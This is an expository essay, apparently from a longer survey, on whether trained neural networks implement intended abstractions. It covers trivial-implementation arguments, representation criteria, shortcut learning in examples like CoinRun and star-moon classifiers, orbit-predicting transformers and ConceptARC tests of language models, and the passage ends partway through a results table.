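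It is also not obvious whose intentions count. A company may commission a program, a designer specify it, programmers write it and strangers use it for something else. For example, people have made pictures by colouring spreadsheet cells, which has little to do with accounting. One could let such uses extend the specification as long as they don't contradict it. This seems right for the pictures, but the rule might also turn some malfunctions into features just because someone finds them useful. In machine learning, the intentions of the people who label the training data may also matter. If they label hovercraft as ships and the company that ordered the detector disagrees, a network that classifies a hovercraft as a ship is correct according to the labels but not according to what the company intended.

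*A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* presents a more radical doubt, modelled on Saul Kripke's argument about meaning. Everything a person has done with the word "plus" fits both addition and a rule that matches addition up to some enormous number and gives 5 after that. Kripke argued that no fact about the person, including any mental state, settles which rule they meant. If he is right, no fact about designers' intentions can fix the function of what they build, and a formal specification doesn't help, because somebody has to interpret its symbols too. The argument is only as strong as Kripke's, which many philosophers reject. It also applies to every use of language, so it gives no special reason to doubt that the makers of a ship detector wanted it to recognise a ship in a dry dock.

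### Does a rock compute?

Wiggershaus (2023), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, observes that philosophers have used "implementation" in two senses and mostly studied them separately. One is the correctness of an artefact with a function. The other is the relation between an abstract computation and any physical system that carries it out, whether or not anyone designed that system. An account of the second might let researchers establish what a system computes without asking what anyone intended it to do.

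The earliest influential attempt is the simple mapping account, which Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* formulates it, a physical system performs a computation if two conditions hold:

- Some mapping takes the system's physical states to the states of the computation.
- Whenever the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, and the system is in a physical state that maps to s₁, the system goes into a physical state that maps to s₂.

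This closely resembles Hoare's condition, since a physical step followed by the mapping has to give the same result as the mapping followed by a computational step. But the account allows any mapping. The encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 map to 0 and the other two temperatures map to 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, so on this account it implements a device that keeps switching a digit between 0 and 1.

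Putnam himself later turned this into a general argument against the idea that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the steps. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam considered an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He argued that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching it. He divided the seven minutes into seven intervals and grouped the rock's physical states by interval, as s₁ to s₇. He then mapped s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B, so that the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, and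 Putnam extended it to those with inputs and outputs.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argued that zeros and ones are not part of physics, so a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because an observer interprets it that way, and an observer could interpret almost anything that way. If Putnam and Searle are right, saying that a laptop runs a certain program is true but uninformative, because the wall behind it runs the same program. Researchers have since proved a related theorem about how freely neural networks can be matched to algorithms.

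Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that whether a system computes is not an objective fact about it. He thinks this threatens a version of the computational theory of mind that we should reject anyway. Most others have tried to restrict the mapping.

**Causal replies.** Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock happened to go through, whereas a programmer's abstraction function also covers lists that no run of the program has produced. Chalmers objects that in a real implementation, whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that maps to B. The rock fails this test because on a cloudier day it might not have gone on to such a state. The requirement also applies to states of the automaton that a particular run never reaches. If the automaton also has a state C that is followed by D, the rock needs states that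 map to C and would lead to states that map to D, and Putnam's construction supplies none.

Chalmers then shows that this is still not enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. The clock's successive states can stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never occur, and with enough dial settings the system implements any automaton without inputs. Chalmers therefore adds that a computation with several components needs a separate physical part for each. This rules out many trivial mappings, but on causal accounts every physical system still performs some computations, which some philosophers consider too permissive.

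**Semantic replies.** Other philosophers hold that a system computes only if it processes representations. This helps when the physical facts don't determine which computation a system performs. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the component computes "and". If high voltage means "false", it computes "or", because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. The causal structure is the same either way, so on this view what the voltages represent determines which function the component computes. But this reply needs a prior account of what the states represent, which is disputed for the middle layers of a trained network. *Computation in Context* (2024) offers a milder version, in which systems implement computations only relative to a labelling of their states, though there can be non-arbitrary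 grounds for choosing one labelling over another.

**Syntactic replies.** One can instead restrict mappings to physical states that are already syntactic, meaning they work like symbols in a string. This excludes the rock's temperatures without appealing to meaning. Defenders of this reply still have to explain what makes a physical state syntactic, and Searle argued that only an observer does.

**Normative replies.** Turner holds that the abstract description must govern the system as well as match it, which allows for the system to make mistakes. If a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, the simple mapping account can treat it as a perfect implementation of some other function, whereas Turner's account treats it as a faulty adding machine. But his account requires somebody to have adopted the specification. This requirement is easy to meet for a calculator but hard for a brain, and it again raises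 the question of whose intentions count.

**Robust mappings.** In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini present a book-length account that draws its restrictions from physics. They require physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, and physical transitions that match the computational ones. Most distinctively, a physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The rock is not computing, because its exact temperature distinguishes the first 0 from the second, while the digit 0 alone does not. The same reasoning seems to exclude Chalmers's clock and dial, since the clock shows how many steps have passed. Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, praises the account's careful treatment of both the physical system and the formal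 description. The account is also demanding, since Anderson and Piccinini argue that many mappings accepted by other restricted accounts are not robust enough.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) gives up on defining physical realization. Philosophers have not managed to define causes, persons or knowledge in simpler terms either, and the paper treats physical realization as another basic notion that can be clarified but not reduced to anything else. Someone who takes this view can deny that the rock computes without first finding the perfect restriction on mappings, but has no general test for settling disagreements about a particular system.

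## Philosophical arguments about abstraction in trained networks

Programmers who prove a program correct start from a specification and an abstraction function. Usually nobody has written either one for the middle layers of a trained network. Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe draw far-reaching conclusions from this in *From Coding To Curing*, a paper about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Programmers write code, but deep learning engineers spend much of their effort "curing" a network's training data. Angius and Plebe illustrate the change with self-driving cars. If a car's network overlooked cyclists at dusk, for example, its makers could not correct a line of code about cyclists. They would probably collect more pictures of cyclists at dusk and train the network again.

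Angius and Plebe argue that what a trained network does depends much more on the data than on the algorithm, and that the algorithm, unlike handwritten code, does not comply with the requested specification. The same training program could produce a ship detector or a tumour detector, depending on the photographs used. They conclude that a trained network is not an implementation under any account that ties an artefact's function to somebody's intentions. In their view, people should judge a network by its experimental validity, much as scientists judge a simulation by comparing it with measurements, rather than call it correct or incorrect.

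### Learned components and their boundaries

D. Sculley and other Google engineers described a related practical problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that learned components erode the abstraction boundaries that let programmers change one part of a program without changing the rest, a problem they summarised as "changing anything changes everything". They attributed this to people using machine learning when they can't specify the behaviour they want without data.

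Suppose a model estimates a ship's length from two independent, equally reliable instruments. Training gives each reading a weight of about 1/2. Then the first instrument wears out, and the variance of its errors triples. After retraining, the weights are about 1/4 for the first instrument and 3/4 for the second, even though the second is as reliable as before.

If another team feeds the estimated length into its own model, that model may learn to compensate for errors in the estimate, and correcting those errors can then make the second model perform worse.

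A trained network can still have a fixed interface that lets the rest of a program send it photographs and receive labels, regardless of how many layers it has. But this interface fixes only the form of the output. A rewritten table should return the same output for every input, whereas a retrained network will return different labels for some photographs, and its makers seldom know in advance which ones.

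### Labels and guidelines as partial specifications

Designers specify some of what a network should do. Labels give the right answer for each training photograph, and the training objective determines how heavily each mistake is penalized. Companies that make chatbots also write guidelines in ordinary language for how the models should behave. Many specifications are also written this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the plain English requirements for an example call-blocking app as a "full-fledged" specification, and notes that engineers often translate such requirements into a formal language only later.

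Labels and guidelines only partly specify the intended concept, though, because a proxy can fit every label as well as the concept does. A written guideline could exclude the water rule by asking for ships "wherever they are", but without an abstraction function nobody could prove that the network follows the guideline.

Experimental validity doesn't remove the need for a specification either. Before a team can measure how often a ship detector is right, it has to decide what counts as a ship, and measurement can't settle whether a hovercraft does. In *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) keeps the idea that machine learning systems can malfunction, but argues that the standard comes from the requirements a system's users converge on in a particular context, not from the designer alone. The standard can therefore change after the system is in use. Manganini also develops formal criteria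 of validity, based on how closely a model matches the system it is about. So one can accept much of what Angius and Plebe say about validity and still hold that a network that misses a ship in dry dock is malfunctioning.

Their argument is stronger for the middle layers, because no label gives the right value for a unit there. Hurshman (2024) argued that the components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this inference with an example from ancient Rome. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but forming plates was arguably still the minerals' function, because this contributed to what the Romans wanted from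 the concrete. In the same way, a network has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose.

On this account, the unit H in the ship detector could have the function of detecting hulls even though nobody planned it. But in the network that relies on water, W also has a function, since it helps find most ships by tracking water. A unit can therefore have a function without matching the intended abstraction. It is also unclear whether W's function is to track water or to track ships by means of water. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in biology, in which activity in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at flies. The activity might represent flies, or any small dark moving thing, since frogs snap at those too.

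The main alternative to defining a component's function by present use is to derive it from the history of training, much as biologists derive the heart's function from natural selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues for present use, because researchers who look inside a model mostly want to explain how it performs the tasks people now give it. On this view, if two companies ran identical copies of a network for different purposes, the same unit could represent different things in each copy.

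### Buckner on transformational abstraction

These arguments leave open how layers of arithmetic could produce anything abstract. Cameron Buckner offered an explanation in *Empiricism Without Magic* (2018), which takes up an old problem for John Locke. If people form the general idea of a triangle by leaving out whatever differs between triangles, the result should be the idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene. George Berkeley objected that nobody can form such an idea, and suggested that people let one particular triangle stand for all the others. Critics complained that neither philosopher explained how the mind gets from examples to abstractions.

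Buckner thinks convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, provide an explanation of abstraction. A convolutional layer looks for the same small pattern, such as a vertical edge, in every part of a picture. A pooling layer then keeps only the strongest response from each neighbourhood. If four neighbouring responses are 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the pooling layer outputs 0.9. If the edge moves slightly and the responses become 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, the output is still 0.9. A network that alternates these layers produces representations that depend less and less on "nuisance variation", such as an object's position or angle. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner*, he said that machine learning can fill gaps in the empiricists' theories by showing how a vaguely brain-inspired mechanism could do some of what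 they described.

Which variations count as nuisances depends on the task and the data. Designers choose the pooling, which makes small shifts in position matter less, but training determines most of what else the network ignores. If a network relies on water to recognize ships, the water is the signal and the shape of the hull may be a nuisance. Buckner does not deny this. Freiesleben points out that Buckner's account leaves open whether networks learn human concepts and whether single units store them.

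### Does a layer hide the background or neglect it?

Suppose one layer of a ship detector contains H and W, where W represents the background, and the next layer contains only a copy of H. One can ask whether the network has hidden the background or neglected it, in Colburn and Shute's sense, though this goes beyond what they claimed.

If a later layer of a network produces identical activations for two photographs of the same ship, one afloat and one in dry dock, nobody could tell from that layer which photograph had water in it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues more generally that deeper layers lose information because each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. This loss looks like abstraction by neglect, which means leaving out some details.

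The later layer neglects the background, while the calculation that removed it is hidden. Someone might object that the water is still in the earlier layer, just as the headers on a message still exist in the lower layers of the internet. But the word "layer" means different things in the two cases. A browser relies on the transport layer to carry out its request, whereas an earlier layer of a network is a previous stage of the calculation and does not carry out the later one. In Colburn and Shute's sense, the level below H is the arithmetic that computes it. That arithmetic is hidden from anybody who looks only at H, although H would have no value without it. The water may even have been essential to the arithmetic, if the network found the hull's outline by its contrast with the sea.

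If the layer keeps both H and W but the output gives W a weight of zero, the network still represents the water but doesn't use it. This can be helpful, since engineers can retrain only the last layer to use a feature that the network previously ignored. But more training could also give W a larger weight, and no module boundary prevents this.

Räz discusses the information bottleneck theory, according to which training balances accurate prediction against compression, so that a layer keeps what helps to predict the labels and drops much of the rest. Researchers dispute whether real networks work like this. Räz illustrates the theory with research on colour words by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found that the way different languages divide up the colours closely matches what the theory predicts. Languages with fewer colour words make coarser divisions. Even if the theory is right about networks,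 it gives no reason to expect them to learn the abstraction their designers intended. If water perfectly predicted the labels, a layer could keep only the information about water, discard the ships and still predict every label correctly.

### Human concepts and single units

Freiesleben examines the popular argument that networks do what people do, so they must have learned the same concepts, and that these concepts must be somewhere in the network, perhaps in individual units. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes might rely on such concepts, such as the shape of a sweater or the presence of laces. But it might also use fine textures that people never notice, or incidental features of the dataset, such as the background.

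Engineers often take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data. This would hardly work if the network had learned only accidents of the first dataset, so some of its features must be general, though they need not be human concepts. On the other hand, noise that people can't see can make a network classify a photo of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that networks also use patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict the right class in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

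Freiesleben is more sceptical about single units. Using a method called network dissection, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the parts of a picture that a unit responds to most strongly with the parts that people had labelled as a concept, such as an aeroplane. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 4%, which was the threshold for calling a unit a detector of the concept. The best examples in the paper reached only about 30%. In the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of the units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit, although up to 37 units matched "airplane".

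When a follow-up study removed units, performance on a class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if the 37 units share a job, removing one may do little harm even though removing all of them would do a lot. But anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that any one of the units represents aeroplanes by itself. Leavitt and Morcos also found that reducing how much units specialise in particular classes could improve a network's performance, so a network doesn't need specialised units to do well.

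A concept may instead be spread over many units, or even several layers. Räz cites an experiment in which researchers reused parts of a trained network for a new task. The network performed worse when they kept only some of a group of consecutive middle layers fixed than when they kept all of them fixed, which suggests that neighbouring layers work together.

### How much the observer contributes

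Räz starts from a modest view of what it takes to have a concept. A concept has an extension, which is everything that falls under it, and a meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes that cats are animals and usually have fur. A network shows some grasp of an extension if its activations distinguish the right cases. It may also learn something about meaning. Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars had developed a detector for aeroplanes without being trained to detect them. If that is right, the network learned a connection between hangars and planes.

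But the observers chose the description "aeroplane" by matching the unit against a fixed list of concepts, and the best match can be wrong if the right concept isn't on the list. Looking at the pictures directly wouldn't resolve this, because the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that a network "may see a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane". The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem for translators. If somebody says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit, and pointing at more rabbits won't show which meaning is right.

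The network's case is often easier to resolve than Quine's, because researchers can test the unit on shiny tubes that aren't planes. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic pictures. A researcher could generate pictures of tubes with bars and see whether the unit responds. The same approach would reveal that H responds to factories with chimneys. But researchers can only test alternatives they have thought of, and they may never think of the right one if the network uses a concept that people lack.

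### Boge's functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes a middle position between crediting networks with concepts and dismissing them as statistics. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays all the same causal roles as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. If H did everything a concept of a ship would do in sorting the training photographs, but not when the network had to deal with a barge, it would be a functional concept proxy for "ship". Water, the proxy in the ship example, is not a proxy in Boge's sense because it is a feature of the photographs rather than part of the network.

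Boge sets a fairly modest standard for real concepts. They should be fairly stable, open to revision, and able to combine with others. For example, a dog might treat another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treat a third as a threat. It makes sense to credit the first dog with separate concepts of the two animals and the two roles, because it combines them in different ways. People also enrich concepts by connecting them to others. Biology students may start with little more than the word "epigenetics" and gradually link it to diabetes, antibiotics and much else.

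Boge doubts that networks can do the same, partly because training usually minimises a single objective, and partly because some philosophers think representation requires consciousness, which there is little evidence that networks have. The first reason is weaker for today's language models, which are trained in several stages with different objectives. Boge also expected that systems that take in several kinds of input might make it easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts, and such systems are now common.

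The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door probably has a functional concept proxy for "person", though the door's makers put it there, whereas networks can develop their own. Under this definition, one failure is enough to show that something is a mere proxy, but no number of successes quite establishes that it is a concept.

Boge worries mainly about networks that succeed because they have picked up a real pattern for which people have no concept. Boge calls such a network an "Actually Smart Hans", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people who questioned it. Researchers use the horse's name for systems that get the right answers from misleading cues. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, matched experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases in a 2020 competition.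 Earlier that year, a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, had remarked that the original AlphaFold improved predictions but had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Designers who only wanted accurate shapes got them, but they can't easily compare the network's abstraction with an intended one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the word "representation". Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that people confuse a functional sense, which concerns the role something plays in a system, with a relational sense, in which a scientific model represents its target. Duede thinks deep learning models represent their targets in the relational sense, as highly idealised models. A ship detector as a whole could represent ships in this sense even if no unit inside it represented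 ships.

### Harding's three criteria

Researchers often explain a model's mistakes by what it represents. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone might say that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks how one could test such an explanation, and suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

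- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding regards these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a strict definition. The test for information is whether a probe trained on some inputs can predict the property for others. The underlying quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Half of the 1,000 photographs in the ship example show ships, so somebody who hasn't seen a photograph has 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. Somebody who knows W can be right 95% of the time, which leaves

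−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

So W carries about 0.71 bits of information about ships. The result is very different for other sets of photographs. In this table, H is a perfect detector of hulls:

| Photographs | Information about ships in W | Information about ships in H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original 1,000 | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| 500 ships in dry dock and 500 empty seas | 1 bit | 1 bit |
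| All 2,000 together | 0.002 bits | 1 bit |

For the dry docks and empty seas, W is perfectly informative about whether a ship is present, because water there always means no ship. In the combined set, this pattern and the original one almost cancel out.

Harding would test whether the system uses information about the property by changing the activations so that they carry less of it but are otherwise the same, and checking whether the system performs worse. This is difficult, partly because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding therefore uses a range of simple, successful probes in place of the later layers, and requires a change that makes all their predictions less certain. Another difficulty is that the same activations may carry information about something else. For example, a model may need information about both which nouns are singular and the sentence's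 structure to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves", and an attempt to erase one could damage the other.

Whether the network that relies on water counts as using information about ships depends on which probes count as successful. If only near-perfect probes do, they must depend on H. Scrambling H makes these probes uncertain but doesn't change the network's output, so the network does not use the information. But if 95% accuracy is enough, a probe that reads W also counts, and the researcher has to scramble W too. The network then does worse, which suggests that it does use information about ships, and in a sense it does, because W carries some.

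W could also meet the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding counts activations as incorrect when they lead the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property it lacks, and W does this when an empty sea makes the network answer "ship". Some philosophers would deny that this is misrepresentation, because the unit is working normally and only the surroundings are unusual. On the original photographs, W can pass all three tests as a rather poor representation of ships. On the combined set, it fails because it carries almost no information about ships. A team using Harding's criteria to check for the intended abstraction has to choose inputs that include the concept without its likely proxies and the proxies without the concept. The team would also need images of barges and factories to catch a version of H that actually detects tall things on long, low ones.

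Harding has since co-written *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which applies the criteria to systems that implement a simple algorithm.

### Recent arguments about language models

*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding ties representation too closely to particular tasks. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city. The paper instead proposes that a state represents a feature if the system can exploit the information in the state, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. W doesn't enable a network to find ships robustly, since it stops working in a dry dock. But the paper claims only that its conditions are sufficient, and takes no position on whether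 they are necessary, so W may still represent ships.

The paper also drops the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help explain failure, as correct representation helps explain success. But what a representation explains depends on how the system uses it. A person who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways needs a map that is right only about the highways.

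*Representation in large language models* cites two experiments against the view, held by some critics, that language models have only an enormous table of memorised responses and nothing like a map. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. In one version they left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, yet 99.98% of the model's moves in ordinary games were legal. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. With randomly shuffled names it was 13%. A table of memorised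 pairs would not have helped with the rotated colours, so the model seems to have used the structure of the colour space.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires that, for a state to count as a representation, the system's operations must be sensitive to what the state is about, and not merely to its position in a statistical or syntactic space. A statistical relationship is not enough. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to represent it. It is hard to know what would satisfy this requirement. The ship detector multiplies H by a weight in the same way whatever H is about, but ordinary software also manipulates numbers and symbols without regard to their meaning, so too strict a reading would exclude handwritten programs as well.

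Philosophers also disagree about whether language models represent things in the world or only the words people use for them. *Representation in large language models* leaves this open, and Harding sets it aside. On the deployment view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next word. If one of its internal states helps by carrying information about grapefruits, then carrying that information is the state's function. But if the state helps only by tracking what people usually write about grapefruits, designers who wanted facts have a proxy, which will fail wherever people usually write something false.

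## Evidence from behaviour: right answers by unintended rules

Researchers can often work out which rule a network follows without looking inside it, by testing it on inputs for which the intended concept and its likely proxy give different answers. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe an old experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats see colours poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for the smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

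Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but failed when the shapes appeared in other places, because it was classifying them by location.

The location rule scores 0% if every shape is in the "wrong" corner, as the water rule does on dry docks and empty seas. If the shapes are in random corners, it scores about 50%, while a network that uses shape still scores 100%. Scores in between are harder to interpret, since a network may weigh both features together or use each for some of the pictures.

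### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind on a system that acts rather than just classifies uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In each computer-generated level, the player starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In the ordinary version, the coin is always at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) used this version to train an agent, a program that chooses the player's moves, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

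The designers had specified the reward correctly, but the agent earned it by a rule they did not intend. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

The experiment shows that the agent did not simply seek the coin wherever it was, but not what it did instead. "Keep going right" and "find the wall at the end" would both explain the result. To distinguish these rules, someone would have to test the agent on a level that ends on the left, and even then other explanations would remain possible.

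### Ellipses and forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict the orbits of planets had acquired Newtonian mechanics. Johannes Kepler had described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

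For a single planet orbiting a much heavier sun, a program that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can make the same predictions for every future position. Testing only their predictions of the planet's next position therefore won't distinguish the two programs.

The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written out as a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

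They then tested the network on new tasks, using what they call an inductive bias probe. They train the whole network a little further on a few examples of a new task and look at how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe decodes the network's activations. Many functions fit a few examples, so the one the network learns indicates which situations it treats as alike. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two situations as alike when the masses, relative positions and relative velocities are similar. After training on 100 small tasks of this kind, the network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

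One new task was to predict the force on a planet. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from this predictor's outputs all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

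In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three general-purpose language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor too. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so this result shows only that they didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers.

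Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random starting numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins were initially no more similar than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its bin's numbers had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Because the network couldn't recover distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law about them.

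Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits, entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newtonian mechanics needs only two, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

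and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. They then tried to decode forces and the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same kind of network can come to resemble Newton's model or Kepler's depending on how many past positions it receives, a design choice unrelated to gravity. The Keplerian networks, which received more past positions, also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A team that wanted Newton's abstraction but chose its network by accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The evidence that these networks are Newtonian or Keplerian comes only from decoding, so they may not use the forces or ellipses in their predictions. Liu and colleagues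 didn't report how their networks adapt to new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer proxy in the board game Othello. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and most of the networks' top choices were legal. They then gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. They calculated two scores. The first is high if a network gives the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board, and the second is high if it gives different answers for different boards. A network that always answered 0 would get a perfect first score but fail on the second.

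Learning to predict moves raised the first score for four of the five designs but lowered the second for all five, compared with networks never trained on Othello games. The transformer's second score fell from 0.84 to 0.62. A likely reason is that two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves can treat them as one. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but had the right set of legal moves, which is the information that training on move prediction had rewarded.

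### Performance and competence in ConceptARC

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A student may score well without that ability by memorising the answers, or score badly despite having it by misreading the questions. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to puzzles that people designed around particular concepts.

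The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of grids of coloured cells and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored up to 88% on one set of ARC puzzles, which many took as a sign of humanlike abstract reasoning. ConceptARC, a simpler collection from 2023, has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different".

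Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented each puzzle once as an image and once as text, in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, the researchers used answers that an earlier study had collected from people, who saw the puzzles as images. The table shows the percentage of grids that were exactly right, with the models at medium reasoning effort:

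| | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Humans | | 73.0 | | |

Some of these differences have little to do with reasoning. Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

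The team then read the rules and sorted them into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The colour numbers were arbitrary, but Gemini's rule happened to pick out the right objects in the demonstrations. It picked out the wrong ones on the test grid, so Gemini's answer was wrong.

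Such a rule often gives the right answer. The next table covers only the puzzles that each model or person solved, and shows the percentage of stated rules in each class. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-intended | 72.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
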